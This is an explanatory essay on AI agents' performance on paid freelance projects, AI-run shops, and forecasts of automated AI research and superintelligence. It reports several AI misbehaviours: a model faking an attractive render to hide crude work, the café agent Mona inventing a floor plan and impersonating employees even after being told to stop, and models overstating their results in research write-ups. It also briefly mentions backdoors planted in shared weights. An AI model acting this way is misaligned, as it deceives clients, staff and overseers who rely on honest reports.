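Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that clients have paid for. The projects come from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

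When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026).

A lack of continual learning can't explain many of these failures, because each project is separate and is judged only against a human freelancer's work. In an early analysis, 45.6% of failures involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, and some projects failed in both ways. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the result. Developers could fix all of these problems without giving models any way to learn from one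 client to the next.

But the index leaves out most of what Patel's video editor does, because it excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients or take a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

Fable 5's scores fall sharply as the work gets messier. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, graders preferred the human's answer less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, where each task represents a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, Wiblin reports that Fable 5 completed everything only about 3% of the time. Some of that contrast comes from the grading, because AI judges marked the recent GDPval answers and can be more lenient than humans. When the Center for AI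 Safety tried an AI judge on its own projects, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has put them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin says both just about work. The café's manager, an AI system called Mona, hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés run by people fail, so the losses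 alone are weak evidence that the agents manage badly.

Mona's mistakes had several causes. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. A person would probably learn to stop doing this, but a reminder might also solve the problem. It invented a floor plan for an application to the police. It also impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. That could be a failure to learn from correction, but if a human manager did it, we would suspect them of dishonesty before we suspected they had forgotten the instruction.

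The shop's manager gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Models have a similar weakness in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which they start with $500 and run a vending machine. They now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The models don't work out how to play the game. A sensible person would do that near the start, so a lack of months of experience doesn't explain the models' failure.

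### Where the tax forecast stands

Patel had put even odds on AI doing his business's taxes by 2028. Douglas and Bricken had expected agents to operate a computer well enough for this by the end of 2026. Patel gave three reasons for doubting them in June 2025:

1. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and processing images makes each attempt more expensive.
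2. The internet supplied vast amounts of text for training, but there is no comparable collection of people using computers.
3. Even simple ideas take a long time to get working. Patel counted two years from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it was closer to a year and a half.

Long attempts look like less of an obstacle now. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 the best models could often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. The shortage of data has lasted longer. In July the Center for AI Safety still listed operating professional software among agents' weakest skills, though practice on imitation websites could change that quickly. As for slow engineering, coding agents went from unreliable to widely useful within about two months in late 2025, but only after the labs had made them their top priority.

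Douglas and Bricken's forecast has a few weeks left and will probably prove too early. Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of the freelance projects, and none of them requires it to ask a supplier for a missing invoice, as preparing taxes might. A tax return also has to be correct. But the best score on the index has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, so even odds by 2028 still seem reasonable, and perhaps cautious.

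An AI could do the taxes without learning anything on the job. Unlike Patel's video editor, it could start from scratch every year with the receipts and the previous return.

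## Whether automated AI research can supply the missing ability

Daniel Kokotajlo answered Patel in June 2025. He thought AI systems would soon help to invent real on-the-job learning, so he didn't propose a substitute for it. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people at everything else. In a comment at the Dwarkesh Podcast, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he said Patel's essay was "basically how I think about things as well".

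Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers in early 2028 and thought they would be roughly as hard to build as Patel's tax agent, so he and Patel differed by less than a year on that milestone. Their one serious disagreement was about when continual learning would arrive. Patel gave it even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave it even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers to speed up the search for better algorithms, and fully automated researchers to speed it up again, so that an innovation that seemed due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

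He didn't expect a single breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune a model on new data every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of that data comes from the model's own work. A more elegant method replaces this one in mid-2027.

Patel rejected this kind of argument in December 2025, comparing it to the old joke about losing money on every sale but making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher lacking "the basic learning capabilities that children have" would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had spent most of a century looking for.

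That conclusion assumes that a researcher must have an ability before discovering how to build it, and Patel didn't defend that assumption. Engineers design aircraft without being able to fly. Evolution produced human learning without any understanding, though it needed an enormous number of attempts. Research also leaves better records than most work. A model can read papers, code and past results at the start of a session, so forgetting may hinder an automated researcher less than an automated video editor.

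A weaker, more plausible premise is that good researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by watching their own fail for months. If models can't learn this from reading or training, automated research might produce many small improvements without finding a way to give models continual learning.

### Copies that pool what they learn

In 2025 Patel imagined a different route to superintelligence, in which copies of a model pool what they learn at work. He called it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it couldn't begin until somebody solved continual learning. Greenblatt added that the explosion might be slower if learning from few examples took a lot of computation.

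By December Patel also expected more gradual progress. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and which developers were still improving. He thought labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected rivals to copy any early success soon, so he didn't think the first lab would pull far ahead. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely come across anything important that the others had missed.

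In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel was less confident that rivals would keep up. The best model would attract the most useful work, learn from it and get further ahead, so labs would want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic had used Mythos internally from February but released it to the public only in June, and with continual learning it would have missed four months of experience. The previous December, Patel had pointed out that earlier feedback loops of this sort had done very little to reduce competition. He didn't explain in August why this one would be different.

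Pooling has practical problems too. Patel estimated that chips running the open model DeepSeek V3 must handle more than 2,400 requests at once to be fully used, and that one person with a private set of weights might get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency. If learning requires changes to all the weights, large organisations would probably get their own models well before a podcast did. Labs would also have to combine the changes from many copies without letting a malicious user plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. Patel expected them to solve the merging problem "in due time", but gave no date for that or for continual learning.

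### Why Patel changed his forecast

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected superintelligence soon after that, because automated research would make so much progress in a single year. He no longer thought that AI had to learn on the job before it could become superintelligent. Kokotajlo had told him much the same thing seventeen months earlier.

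AI's results in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect ideas and make discoveries. Now they were doing so in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results. Ord had objected that there was little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

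He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so inventing group theory is worth more to them than settling one hard conjecture. AI labs mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can run an experiment to find out. Patel gave the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. A very persistent system with wide knowledge of the literature might find more combinations like that.

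Patel could shorten his forecast so much and keep his objection because he expects automated research to produce systems that are general in the way people are. He expects it to fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into one year. One reader, who used AI at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used it. Patel agreed that models are "currently worse than humans at almost everything", and GPT-6 still can't edit his videos. But it does basically everything much better than GPT-3.

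In August, Patel still held that an AI that had to rely on notes between sessions couldn't do whole jobs as well as people. But his own office seems to get some use out of notes. In a sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says a bot uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and send him the best clips for review. The message is an advertisement, but picking clips was one of the tasks on which he had given models 5/10.

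### How much faster research has become

Patel's best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

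The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Patel also cited figures from the labs. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing a lot of work to AI, but they don't measure how much this speeds up the research.

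In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI's help. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but later became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. A lab whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips, and Tadepalli expects those extra chips to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

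He also distrusts what researchers report about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that AI sped up their work by as much as twelvefold. Tadepalli calculated that making every researcher even seven times faster would be worth about as much as having 49 times as many of them, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. At OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

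OpenAI's question probably understates the total benefit because GPT-5.2 was already useful. But it still makes a twelvefold speed-up hard to believe, and Patel's forecast depends on the acceleration continuing to grow.

### Whether models can invent a learning method

A model can speed up research by doing the engineering, even if people still come up with the ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could come up with the ideas too. The models had to discover a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen.

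The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. It closely resembles the self-distillation that Patel suggested in June as a way to move what a model learns in a session into its weights. So the experiment came fairly close to testing whether AI could invent a part of continual learning.

With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

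This is one technique, and Epoch AI picked it after it had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably have missed it too. A lab could also run thousands of attempts and keep the best, but identifying the best is harder when the AI researcher exaggerates its results. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that models may keep running into limits because they can't check their own work well enough.

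Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, separates engineering from ideas more sharply. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering in a few years, and thinks it reasonable that AI will automate research on model designs and pre-training data selection within two or three years. He doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". On that view, automated research would mostly produce cheaper and better versions of what labs already have. Patel's video editor might still benefit, but only if a better version of a current model is enough for the job.

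### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve on it. She called turning vague goals into scores that a model can't exploit "most of the game of making AGI". Continual learning is hard to score this way. Patel's test takes six months and depends on his taste, so a lab can't run it a thousand times to compare methods.

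Patel suggested other measures, such as how well a model predicts text held out of its training data, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. Patel added that a better learning method tends to improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

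This is a good answer for learning methods. A lab doesn't need a perfect measure of a good employee if it has some test on which better learners reliably do better. Games look promising as such a test, and models have recently improved at learning from them. In Epoch AI's July test, no model got better at *Earthborne Rangers* with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over 10 games. They presumably did this with fixed weights, using what they had recorded from earlier games.

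That removes some of the best evidence for Patel's claim that models don't improve with practice, although playing a board game is different from doing a job.

Wu also thought Patel had dismissed the data problem too easily. Patel replied that, in his study with Han, the improvements in public training data came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. But that study covered pre-training. In December Patel had pointed to the doctors and PhDs who write examples for later stages of training, and automated AI researchers may find these experts harder to replace.

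### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli objects more broadly that METR measured the automation of AI research, while Patel is forecasting superhuman ability in every field. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI research could be automated soon. They doubt that this would quickly lead to superhuman ability in other fields, because AI may need data from law, business or medicine that nobody can collect inside a lab.

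Patel relies on the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which made models better at almost everything. But labs also used far more chips over that period. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 2020 to 2026, it rose about 15,000-fold. It would rise only fivefold in the single year that Patel imagines, so better methods would have to make up a factor of about 3,000, as well as match everything they contributed the first time.

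Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated AI research can supply the missing ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that the next three years will bring a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself many times over with roughly fixed computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, and expects models' inefficient use of data to "melt away" once AI has fully automated the research. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also thinks real-world experience may not be essential. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that people would have very little chance of competing with an AI, even one trained entirely inside a data center.

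Patel's old objection could still be the reason his new forecast fails. In September he asked Beren Millidge what the most likely technical explanation would be if there were no superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered that models would excel at whatever people put into a benchmark but fail to generalise beyond it, and that continual learning would prove extremely hard. He thought this unlikely.

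### What the forecasts date

Forecasts from late 2026 are easy to confuse because they give dates for different events. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, distinguish two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives his own odds for the first.

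| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
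| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Erdil's two dates are compatible, since he can think an early explosion is possible and still expect full automation to take much longer.

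These forecasts aren't independent. METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project, and Patel lists it first among his evidence. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. If Tadepalli is right about computing power for experiments, several of these dates would all have to move later.

None of the forecasters gives a separate date for continual learning. But an AI that could automate all white-collar work would have to be able to do the work of Patel's video editor, whether by learning on the job or in some other way. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do that work by the end of 2027, which Patel had not expected until 2032.
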